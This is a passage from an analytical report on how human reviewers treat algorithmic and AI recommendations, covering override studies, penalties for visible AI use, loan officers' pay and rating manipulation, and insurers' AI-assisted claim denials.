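For every 1,000 pictures, the workers whose switching was visible made 43 fewer switches and got 27 fewer answers right. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog simulated what would have happened if the other workers had rejected a random 14% of the advice they accepted, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The extra rejections therefore had little or nothing to do with whether the AI was wrong, which makes this the clearest evidence of a reflexive veto.

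To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their profiles would compliment them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgement. Among workers whose AI use was private, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also reveal whether they had relied on the AI more than average. This suggests that the second group worried about seeming unsure of themselves. But Almog had also reminded them that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the compliment could address this, which may explain some of the difference. Hard work was still the most popular choice in both groups.

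Half of the workers whose switching was visible were also reassured that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much as the rest. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Their fear of a penalty seems reasonable, given how they scored one another. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them partly according to how well a partner did in the second job. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly. On average, they penalised three switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. This has some logic, since of two workers with the same final score, the one who switched less probably got more right unaided. But the scorers were supposed to be predicting performance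 with the AI, which was also available in the second job.

The experiment supports the general idea of a career concern better than it supports Weitzner's model, which assumes that some workers are more accurate than the algorithm. None of Almog's workers beat the AI alone. They may still have believed that a good worker would, or they may have wanted to look confident whether or not confidence signaled skill. Almog also did not test how workers would treat advice from another person. Weitzner points out that the same reasoning applies to any forecast that both the worker and the manager can see, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

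People avoid being seen to follow an AI even when their careers are not at stake. For *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave the same kind of task to 220 people, who could earn a bonus only by being accurate. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end to learn whether they had won it. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and was right 2.7 percentage points less often. They accepted a lower chance of a $5 bonus to avoid brief embarrassment in front of a stranger. A reviewer may therefore have an interest in seeming independent even if her employer has made sure that this cannot affect her pay or promotion.

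### How people judge those who use AI

Other research confirms that people think less of colleagues who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to doubt their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and people did judge AI users this way. According to the team's earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants thought employees who got help from AI were lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with money at stake, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

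People who use AI can be judged less competent even when their work is identical. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers assessed the same piece of code. They rated its author's competence 9% lower, on average, if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

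Doctors face a similar problem with patients. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a 2026 study, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The prejudice is older than modern AI. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Almog cites a 2025 study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians themselves thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

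These studies are about getting help from AI, which differs from reviewing its output. Unlike a doctor who chooses to use AI and advertises it, a reviewer has to look at the output because that is her job. The penalty is relevant to her only if people interpret frequent agreement with the AI as dependence on it, as Almog's workers did when they scored one another.

The doctor's incentives may also change if something goes wrong. In the malpractice experiments by Tacconelli and colleagues, people generally judged a harmful treatment decision more favourably if the AI had recommended it. A doctor may therefore impress patients and colleagues by ignoring an AI's advice, yet be easier to defend in court if she followed it. Whether reputation or legal protection matters more to her probably depends on how often her decisions lead to visible harm. A dermatologist reassuring people about harmless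 moles has more to gain from looking independent than a surgeon whose patients sometimes die.

### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

If experts wanted to assert their superiority over machines, they might correct an AI more readily than a colleague who made the same mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed grade of five out of ten, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an eight, so the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved a two, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

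| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers deferred to the AI on the harsh grade, which is the opposite of a reflexive veto. They corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the corrected grades were 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair grade with the AI label. The small difference for lenient grades could easily be chance.

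The label changed how teachers treated the grade, but the experiment does not show that they had anything to gain by it, so it is not evidence of a status motive in either direction. The teachers answered a survey, for which the researchers gave €0.50 to charity, and no head teacher or colleague would judge them by their answers. Someone who defers to an AI in an anonymous survey might still contradict it in a staff meeting.

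Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference to the teachers' opinions of the grader, particularly of its ability and sense of responsibility. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own data, because it requires teachers to have thought the harsh AI more able than the harsh colleague, and teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both scenarios. Teachers gave these opinions after choosing their grades, so some may have been justifying grades they had already chosen. The researchers describe their evidence on causes as only suggestive.

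Almog varied who would see the decision but always used advice from an AI, while Goulas and colleagues varied the source of the advice but had nobody watching. A researcher would have to vary both to find out whether experts feel a particular need to look better than machines. If teachers rejected an AI's grades more often when the head teacher was watching, but rejected a colleague's grades equally often either way, that would be good evidence of a motive specific to AI.

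### Telling a reflexive veto from a good override

It is rarely possible to infer a reviewer's motive from a single override, since a reflexive veto can be right by luck. Her overall record is more informative, but the share of her overrides that correct an error can be misleading. In the earlier example of three equally skilled reviewers, the one whose payoffs matched the public's corrected an error in only 11 of her 43 overrides, yet all 43 were justified on the evidence she had.

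The bail study by Angelova and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compare her results with the misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70 it considered least risky. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will do just as well. She does worse only if the people she releases by overriding the algorithm are riskier than the people she detains by overriding it. By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

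Some of the algorithm's 70 would be people the judge had jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator who used high override rates to identify bad judges would therefore fail, as would the manager in Weitzner's model.

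This is strong evidence about the quality of overrides but weak evidence about motive. Weitzner suggests that concern for reputation could explain part of the judges' poor performance. But a judge who honestly misjudges defendants would leave the same record as one who wants to look independent, and the findings about the weaker judges mostly suggest misjudgement. These judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. In a survey, they also attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. That could be an overreaction to a vivid example or a fear of blame, but it has no obvious connection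 with wanting to outdo an algorithm.

Overconfidence, which Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment, is another explanation that doesn't involve reputation. An overconfident person will override the AI just as often in private, but someone protecting her reputation should do so more often when others can see.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no agreed right answer. A selective American university used AI to score applications from 1 to 10 by how likely the applicant was to be admitted. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. For each applicant, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

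When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The experiment found no clear sign that officers deferred to the scores, which should have helped the applicant, or contradicted them to show independence, which should have hurt.

But it cannot rule out a modest effect. The two scores typically differed by only about two points, and the university admitted about 4% of these applicants. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, and a rise of 1.1 would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

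The experiment provides even less evidence about motive. The score indicated which applications deserved attention but didn't recommend admitting or rejecting anyone, so an officer who disagreed with it was not visibly overriding anything. Every applicant had a score, so the researchers could not compare the officers' decisions with decisions made without scores. The officers may have read each application carefully and formed their own view, or they may have ignored the scores because they disliked the idea of a machine doing their job. To distinguish these explanations, the university would have to vary whether anyone could compare the officers' decisions with the scores, as Almog did with the freelancers.

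## Pay tied to loan volume in credit underwriting

A loan officer's bonus is easier to measure than a reviewer's concern for her reputation, because the bank puts the bonus terms in writing. Banks typically tie these bonuses to the amount an officer lends, so she earns something by approving a loan and nothing by refusing it. This gives her a reason to override a computer model's recommendation to refuse a loan, even when the recommendation is sound, and to accept a recommendation to lend without looking for problems.

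The main studies of how pay affects underwriting (deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms) use data from around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. The people studied used conventional credit-scoring models, or in one case no model, rather than current AI systems. More recent studies cover machine learning but provide less direct evidence about pay.

### How an application passes through a bank

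Suppose a shop owner applies to borrow €10,000. A loan officer collects the owner's details, a model turns them into a score, and the bank checks whether the score meets its minimum. At many banks, the officer then adds her own judgement before she or a small committee makes the final decision. The officer can influence the result at every stage.

| Stage | What is supposed to happen | How the officer can change the result |
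|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The officer enters the applicant's income, costs, savings and debts | Enter flattering figures or leave out a debt |
| Score | The model calculates a credit rating | Change the inputs and ask for a new rating |
| Cut-off | The bank rejects anyone whose rating is too poor | Override the rejection, if the bank allows it |
| Discretion | The officer interviews the applicant and adds her own opinion | Rate the applicant too favourably or ignore a bad impression |
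| Final approval | The officer or a committee sets the amount and terms | Argue for the loan, or approve too large a sum |

Scoring models rely on "hard information", facts such as income and debts that an officer can type into a form. "Soft information", such as an officer's impression that a shop owner does not understand her own accounts, is harder to record. Discretion lets officers use soft information, but it also lets them favour the decision that pays them. Some banks therefore remove that discretion and decide by the score alone.

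### Re-entering data until the application passes

Removing discretion did not solve the problem at the European bank that Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. The fullest figures come from the 2013 version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, which covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

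The bank's model rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the data and request another rating. After making the loans, the bank checked the documents for only a random sample of them. Its official records kept only the last rating attempt. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but officers generally did not know this.

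An officer could earn a bonus of up to 25% of her fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of her loans but not on whether the borrowers repaid them. A better rating increased her fee slightly, but the average fee for completing a loan was about 20 times the gain from improving a rating by one point. She therefore had the most to gain from raising the ratings of applications that had narrowly failed.

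Berg and colleagues give the example of a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 on 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer cancelled it |
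| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Bank made the loan |

The officer changed the debts from €10,000 to €19,000, saw the application fail, and changed them back. The model's rating was correct for a customer with €10,000 of debts, but this customer probably owed about twice as much.

The wider evidence comes from 1 January 2009, when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' lending targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of times officers tried an application.

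| First rating | Attempts when the cut-off was 14 | Attempts when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Officers began making far more attempts for applicants with a first rating of 12, who used to pass and now narrowly failed. They made fewer attempts for applicants with a first rating of 15, who used to fail narrowly and were now well short. Over the whole period, about 16% of applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last one.

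Borrowers whose final rating was right at the cut-off defaulted more often when the loan officer had made extra attempts, which suggests that the attempts were not all honest corrections of typing mistakes. If they were, an applicant whose rating improved from 12 to 11 would be as likely to repay as anyone else with an 11. But when the cut-off was 11, 10.1% of borrowers with a final rating of 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% if she had made one or two. When the cut-off was 14, the figures for borrowers with a 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. For ratings safely inside the cut-off, extra attempts made no significant difference to the default rate.

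Defaults were also more common when the attempts were quick and when the officer had reduced the applicant's costs or debts. She could do that by ignoring a bill or a loan, whereas adding income required documents.

Some officers may have honestly corrected only the mistakes that hurt an applicant, stopping as soon as the application passed. This is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. If the new data had been accurate, the later change in the rating should have helped predict defaults, as the first rating did, but it did not.

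The study is less conclusive about pay, since every officer could earn the same kind of bonus and there was no comparison group on a fixed salary alone. The evidence against the bonus is that officers with poor results manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year, which makes sense if they were trying to rescue an annual bonus. Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

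The bank's ban on overrides kept officers from changing the model's output, but they could still change its inputs. An auditor with only the official records would have found that the officers and the model agreed every time. The same thing could happen with an AI system if the reviewer supplies its data or can rerun it until she likes the answer. A low override rate would not reveal this, but a log of every attempt might.

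### How volume pay changed the use of information

A large American bank made a better comparison possible in 2005, when it changed the pay of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, analysed more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005. Officers on the new plan gave up a fifth of their salary for a chance to earn a bonus, which was based half on the total amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The other officers kept their fixed salaries.

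The new plan increased the number of loans by 31% and their average size by 15%. It also increased the default rate by 24%, or by 28% according to the 2014 draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*. Under the new plan, 5.2% of borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with about 4.2% of other borrowers.

The bank hoped the bonus would lead officers to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Instead, officers approved a larger share of applications and made larger loans. Under the new plan, 17.4% of approved loans were larger than the customer had requested, compared with about 3.5% under fixed pay.

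On paper, the approved borrowers looked as creditworthy as before. Agarwal and Ben-David found that officers on the new plan gave nearly twice as much weight to external credit scores and almost none to their own risk ratings. They conclude that officers ignored unfavourable soft information. An officer who doubted a shop owner's story but saw a good credit score now had a financial reason to ignore her doubts. This is close to rubber-stamping, since she still held the interview but no longer let it affect her decision.

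That explanation is less certain than the finding that defaults rose, because nobody can directly observe soft information. The 2014 draft gave a different interpretation of the same experiment, reporting that officers' own ratings had gained influence over approvals but did not help predict defaults. In both accounts, the extra lending did not come from better judgement about borrowers.

The bank assigned officers to the new plan according to which of its two personnel systems held their records, rather than at random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004. Officers on the plan lost their bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. This safeguard may have achieved little because the files looked sound. The bank abandoned the plan in early 2006, after its risk managers noticed the defaults.

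### How pay affects an officer's own opinion

Volume pay can also make officers think better of the applicants they approve. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid experienced Indian loan officers to assess real small-business loan applications without a scoring model, and recorded 14,675 decisions. The researchers already knew how each application had turned out, so they could base the officers' pay on the results.

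Under the standard plan that Cole and colleagues describe in the 2012 version of their paper, a loan officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing an application. If p is the chance of default, approving pays 20(1 − p) rupees on average, so an officer who cares only about money will approve anyone whose chance of default is below 50%.

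A bank would want the officer to be much stricter. If it earns 15 on every 100 it lends to a borrower who repays and loses 85 on every 100 it lends to one who defaults, it should refuse anyone with more than a 15% chance of default. To give the officer the same threshold, the bank would have to fine her about 47 rupees for each default. If it instead paid her a flat sum for every approval, she would have no financial reason to refuse anyone.

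In the experiment, officers who received a flat payment for each approval made more loans of lower quality, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size. But they did not approve every applicant, so they must have had other motives, such as conscience or concern for their reputation.

These officers also rated applicants as less risky, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan, even though their pay did not depend on the ratings. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers don't like to think they are approving bad loans, so they persuade themselves that the loans are good. The officers inflated even measures based on financial figures, such as whether a business earned enough to cover its interest payments. A bank that uses these ratings to monitor its lending could mistake a riskier set of loans for a safer one.

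Another plan rewarded officers for good loans and fined them for defaults. It led them to read an average of 0.4 more sections of each file when reading was free. The effect was larger, at 0.8 to 1.2 sections, when they had to pay 3 rupees a section. They also detected more bad loans, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size.

However, a bank has to wait to learn whether borrowers will repay. When Cole and colleagues delayed pay by three months, the officers' effort fell by 5% to 14%. The delay also weakened the harmful effect of volume pay. The officers earned small sums in sessions outside working hours, so the results are better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size in a bank.

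### When discretion adds information

A loan officer's discretion is useful if she has information about the borrower that the model lacks, but she can also use it to serve other interests. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and automated underwriting of car loans using randomly assigned applications. The loans underwritten automatically earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex or risky ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters were more likely to have conflicts of interest with the lender.

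That experiment compared people with a machine, but *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether people can improve on a machine's recommendations. The researchers worked with a company that provides credit scores to suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. A neural network, an early form of the technology behind current AI, recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit. The others saw only the recommendation, but could still set a different limit in practice.

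On average, the suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But this improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no clear difference. The network could apparently learn enough about a small private firm from social media to match what its supplier knew.

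Where suppliers competed for the same customers, the slider made credit risk worse but increased sales. A supplier might reasonably accept more late payments in return for more business, because the network was designed to predict late payment, not total profit. But if a supplier's credit manager earned a bonus on sales, she might accept more risk than her employer would want. Costello and colleagues could not observe individual incentives, so their results do not show which happened.

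### Overriding an AI's refusals

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and had let an AI system make every lending decision from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI rejected so many applications that the business stopped growing as planned. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

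The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides. Of the 18,490 loans from 2024 in the main analysis, the AI had recommended refusing 61%. The data exclude applications the officers turned down, so this figure is not their overall override rate.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much more or less profit each loan made than it would have on the AI's terms. The officers improved the result in 52% of cases, but some large losses brought their average contribution to about −0.5% of the amount lent. The table shows how that contribution varied with the circumstances.

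| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 points |
| Officer wrote long comments about the application | +0.5 points |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 points |
| Officer decided in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 points |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 points |
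| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 points |

The first two rows suggest that officers add value when they learn something in the interview that the AI did not know. The next three are consistent with conflicts of interest. The number of approvals affected an officer's bonus, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress. An officer who was behind, or who wanted to meet a weekly target, had a reason to approve a weak application. The last row probably reflects the difficulty of the case rather than the officer's interests.

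These findings are associations, and the profit estimates don't show whether the company would have been better off refusing the loans that the AI recommended against. When the AI recommended refusal, it still suggested an amount and interest rate, and the researchers calculated what the loan would have earned on those terms. The estimates therefore show only whether officers chose better terms than the AI did.

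In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their past loans. Over the next six months, shared origins and late Friday decisions no longer had a clear effect on profit, and soft information became more useful. But officers who had fallen behind their colleagues still did worse, and complex applications and tiredness did more damage than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new policy made the work more mentally demanding. The study had no comparison group of officers on the old policy, so other changes during the year could have contributed.

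Asking officers to question the AI may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to critically evaluate an AI's recommendations. A bank that pays by volume might not get the same benefit, because its officers would have a financial reason to question the AI's refusals more than its approvals.

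## Reviewers employed by a company that profits from denials

A reviewer has an inherited conflict of interest when her employer profits from one verdict and passes that interest on to her through targets, workloads or appraisals. For example, a doctor who reviews claims for a health insurer may earn a fixed salary with no bonus for upholding a denial, so she may have less at stake than a loan officer on commission. But the insurer gains when it pays for less care, and it decides how she works.

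Suppose an insurer saves $5,000 each time a doctor it employs approves an AI's recommendation to deny care. Her manager can encourage her to approve denials without telling her to, by giving her more files than she has time to read or by asking at her appraisal why she overrides twice as many denials as her colleagues. She then has a personal reason to approve denials, although she gains nothing from any particular one.

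An employer can also get the verdicts it wants by selecting reviewers, without influencing anyone's judgement. If the insurer stops renewing the contracts of the doctors who override the software most, the ones who remain will be those who sincerely agree with it. Their judgement isn't distorted by any interest, since they would reach the same verdicts whatever they stood to gain, but the insurer has still distorted the process by choosing them.

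An employer's profit from denials does not prove that its reviewers wrongly deny requests. Wrongful denials can lead to appeals, lawsuits and lost customers, and reviewing doctors have consciences and licences to protect. Doctors who request approval for a procedure are not neutral either, since they usually earn money by performing it.

Much of the public evidence about insurers comes from lawsuits that no court has decided. Plaintiffs' allegations, journalists' reports based on company documents, and judges' rulings therefore deserve different weight.

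### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is software that the American insurer Cigna uses to process claims. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) also cites ProPublica's finding that one doctor could deny up to 60,000 claims in a month.

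Doctors need 100 hours to sign 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, but would need 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer that lets its doctors sign at the faster rate therefore saves money on their time as well as on care.

If the average is right, the doctors cannot have read many of the files, and most of the denials were rubber-stamped. But the reported figures don't show that the doctors had anything to gain. A doctor who signs denials in batches because her employer set up the job that way may not be exercising any judgement that an interest could distort.

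Cigna disputes this account. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that PxDx does not use AI and resembles software that other insurers and the government have used for years (*AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, 2025). Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 "low-cost tests and procedures". In court, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

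The point about low-cost tests has some merit, because if a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the patient's whole file may add nothing to the decision. But that is a reason to tell customers that software makes the decision, and the plans in the lawsuit said that a medical director would make it.

Six patients brought that lawsuit, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed parts of it to proceed. Cigna had argued that it complied with the plans because its doctors used the software. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans and violated California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. He also dismissed claims by three patients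 whose requests, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

At this stage of a case, a judge asks whether what the plaintiffs allege would break the law if it were true. Drozd ruled on what the plans required, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors had behaved. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked the court for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet considered whether the case could proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients.

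### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, includes a more specific claim about targets. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these patients' care after they leave hospital. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

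The estates of two patients sued in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July 2022 but stopped on 20 July, while his physiotherapist was still recording weakness. *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that naviHealth required its staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, and that it disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the prediction, even if a patient needed more care.

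The target is better supported than the discipline. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the news site STAT found the 1% target for 2023 in naviHealth's internal documents. To support its claim about discipline, the complaint cites a STAT article about what staff said. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and no court has ruled on either claim.

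For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had practically no discretion. If it applied to an average, an employee with 50 patients predicted to stay 20 days each could exceed the predictions by ten days in total, so one patient who needed two more weeks would put her over the limit unless others left early. Either way, the target would work more like an agreement score, with the AI's own output treated as the right answer, than like a quota.

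UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not decide who gets care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve more days in a facility but cannot refuse them. Coordinators who are unsure whether a patient qualifies refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. According to UnitedHealth, only these doctors deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

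Even if that is true, a target for the coordinators could affect the number of denials. UnitedHealth says that coordinators choose the date of each review themselves, with help from nH Predict, and that at the review they either approve more days or refer the patient to a doctor. Suppose the doctors are impartial and deny 30% of the cases they receive. If a target led coordinators to refer 200 patients instead of 100, and the extra cases were half as likely to be denied, denials would rise from 30 to 45. Some of the extra denials might be correct, but the increase would have come from the target, not from any change in the patients.

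The estates also say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients win over 90% of appeals. This is a poor measure of error, since the patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 880 denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. Whatever the error rate, insurers keep the savings from around 90% of their denials.

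In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the estates' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the legal question is whether the company provided the human review it had promised, and a court could answer that without deciding what motivated any reviewer.

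The lawsuit may still produce evidence about motive. UnitedHealth resisted releasing records of how naviHealth pays, assesses and disciplines its staff, arguing that the request was intrusive and the records irrelevant. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to hand over those records for the coordinators and doctors, going back to November 2017. She reasoned that any change in staff incentives when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019 was relevant.

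Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the change. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase could have come from either. Elkins left for later in the case the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

The case is still far from trial. In September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set December 2027 as the date the case would be ready for trial. Elkins told the two sides to propose new dates, so those dates may have changed.

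### How Medicare's WISeR pilot pays for denials

Insurers rarely publish their reviewers' terms of employment, but the US government has published much of how it pays the companies in a new Medicare pilot. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation (approval before treatment), but doctors in these states now need it for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. If a doctor goes ahead without asking, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

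In each state, a private technology company (the "contractor") reviews the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot through 2031.

CMS had reasons to want more checks. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government inspectors found several instances of fraud. Most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect, and CMS has since cut those prices separately.

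The contractor earns nothing for approving a request, but if it denies one, it can earn a share of what Medicare would have spent. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation starts with a benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends in that region when a patient receives the service. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the contractor's work. For a claim the contractor reviews after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount it would actually have paid.

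By contrast, the companies that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson notes in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. They have no such financial reason to prefer a denial.

### What a denial earns after appeals

CMS's explanation gives no percentages, so suppose that a contractor receives 10% of the benchmark after all the adjustments. Nerve stimulators cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF, so denying one would earn the contractor $1,720. Denying an injection with a hypothetical benchmark of $600 would earn it $60.

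The contractor must have a clinician confirm each denial, which might cost $50. It loses its payment if the denial is later overturned, and dealing with the challenge might cost another $150. If r is the chance that a denial is overturned, the contractor can expect to make

payment × (1 − r) − 50 − 150r

The company earns nothing from an approval, whatever happens later. Running the AI costs the same for an approval as for a denial, so that cost can be left out of the comparison.

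| Chance that the denial is overturned | Profit from denying a stimulator | Profit from denying an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,670 | $10 |
| 10% | $1,483 | −$11 |
| 50% | $735 | −$95 |
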